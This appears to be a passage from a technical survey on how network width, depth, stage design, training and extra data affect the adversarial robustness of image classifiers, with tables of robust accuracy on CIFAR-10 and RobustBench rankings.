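Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the stages of a network separately. A wide residual network for CIFAR-10 has three stages, each with twice as many filters as the one before and half the resolution in each direction. They started with width 10 and five blocks in every stage, and used ordinary adversarial training with the same attack size as Wu and colleagues.

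They first trained all 125 networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages. The five most robust networks had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and half as many weights as the standard network, which ranked 45th. Width had a similar effect. Removing filters from either of the first two stages generally lowered robust accuracy, while reducing the last stage from width 10 to width 4 raised it from about 52% to 55%. Removing the last stage entirely lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

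Huang and colleagues then kept these proportions and scaled the whole network.

| Widths of the three stages | Weights | No attack | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

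More filters still helped, but the last quadrupling of the weights added less than half a point. The largest of these networks also beat a uniform network with almost as many weights, by 2.3 points under PGD and by 0.9 under AutoAttack, a stronger attack (50.03% against 49.18%).

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wu and colleagues widened all stages together and adjusted the training to the width, while Huang and colleagues kept the training fixed and redistributed the filters among stages. Ordinary adversarial training corresponds to λ = 1 in a version of the loss that Wu and colleagues also tested. With λ = 1, width 10 was slightly less robust than width 5 (50.12% against 50.87%), but with λ = 2 it was more robust (55.78% against 54.10%). Huang and colleagues may therefore have compared their narrower networks with a wide one that needed a larger λ. They present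 their change as an alternative to stronger regularisation. They also found an advantage of 1.6 points under AutoAttack with TRADES, but finding out whether a narrow last stage is better in itself would require tuning λ separately for each design.

### Do the gains of layers explain the results?

Both studies explain the drawback of width through the Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues prove that, for random fully connected layers, the expected constant is at most the product over all layers of

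σ(√h + √h′)

where h and h′ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of a layer and σ is the standard deviation of its weights. This is the Marchenko–Pastur value for the largest gain of a random matrix, and it grows with width if σ stays fixed. With the usual initialization, however, σ shrinks as layers widen, and each factor stays at 2 when h = h′. The version for convolutional layers also grows with the size of the image. For 3 × 3 filters on 32 × 32 maps, it is about ten times the largest gain that random-matrix theory predicts, because it doesn't take the repeated weights into account.

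Wu and colleagues found that during adversarial training with the same λ, the largest gradients near the training images were generally larger in wider networks. They also proved that the gradient at the input is at most of order √(mH) for a network of width m and depth H whose weights stay close to their random starting values. This is weaker evidence, because an upper bound can grow with width even if the gradient itself doesn't.

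Huang and colleagues came closest to measuring the sensitivity of individual layers. They attacked test images and divided the total absolute change in a block's output by the largest change in any pixel. Narrowing a block lowered this ratio, but partly because a block with fewer filters has fewer outputs to add up. The ratio also dropped at the start of each stage, again partly because the number of outputs halves there. The ratio for the whole network doesn't have this problem, because there are always ten class scores. It fell when they narrowed either the second stage or the last, but robust accuracy improved only when they narrowed the last.

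Lower sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee higher robust accuracy, since a network can become less sensitive by losing information it needs. None of these measurements gives a layer's singular values, so they can't show whether robust networks have smaller or more even gains. Peng et al. and Singh et al. compare stems only by accuracy. The counting rule does exclude a forced null space as the explanation for the stride-2 stem convolutions in the first table, since even 32 filters are more than enough to avoid one. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) recommends particular designs but acknowledges that its findings are empirical and calls for theory. A direct test is possible because the library described in *RobustBench* distributes the weights of more than 80 robust models, and the Fourier method gives the gains of their stems under wrap-around padding.

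### Training, data and the attack

Design choices often have a small effect compared with training. For ConvNeXt-T with a patch stem, pretraining, heavier augmentation and more epochs together raised robust accuracy by 11.5 points, while the new stem added 0.5 to 1 point at each stage. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports a ResNet-50 that is 6.3 and 8.7 points more robust under AutoAttack at 4/255 than two ResNet-50s trained with faster forms of adversarial training.

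Using the same training for every network doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Under the one-step training that Peng and colleagues used, ConvNeXt-T reached 10.5% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-50. With training designed for it, ConvNeXt-T reached 48.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Peng and colleagues attribute such failures to differences in optimiser, learning rate and augmentation. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds that earlier studies rarely held the number of weights fixed, which makes it unclear where the robustness came from.

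Extra data can improve robustness more than changes to width and stem. Peng and colleagues trained a 70-layer residual network of width 16, with 267 million weights, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 50.19% with the original images, 65.02% with a million synthetic images and 70.69% with 50 million. Their redesigned version improved on these figures by 1.94, 1.31 and 0.38 points, so the benefit of the redesign shrank as the data grew.

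The leaders on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, follow the same pattern. In a copy of its tables from April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model is a 94-layer residual network of width 16, which was trained with 300 million synthetic images and reaches a robust accuracy of 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, a 70-layer network of the same width, trained with 50 million synthetic images, leads with 42.66%. For ImageNet, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a ConvNeXt with 198 million weights at 60.1% under AutoAttack at 4/255, and notes that the networks it compares weren't trained identically. Very wide networks can clearly be robust, but the models in these rankings differ in depth, data and training as well as width.

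Even the ranking depends on the attack. MeanSparse, a method that modifies the activations of an already trained network, appeared to raise the accuracy of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network to 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the method reduced that to 73.10%, below the unmodified network's accuracy.
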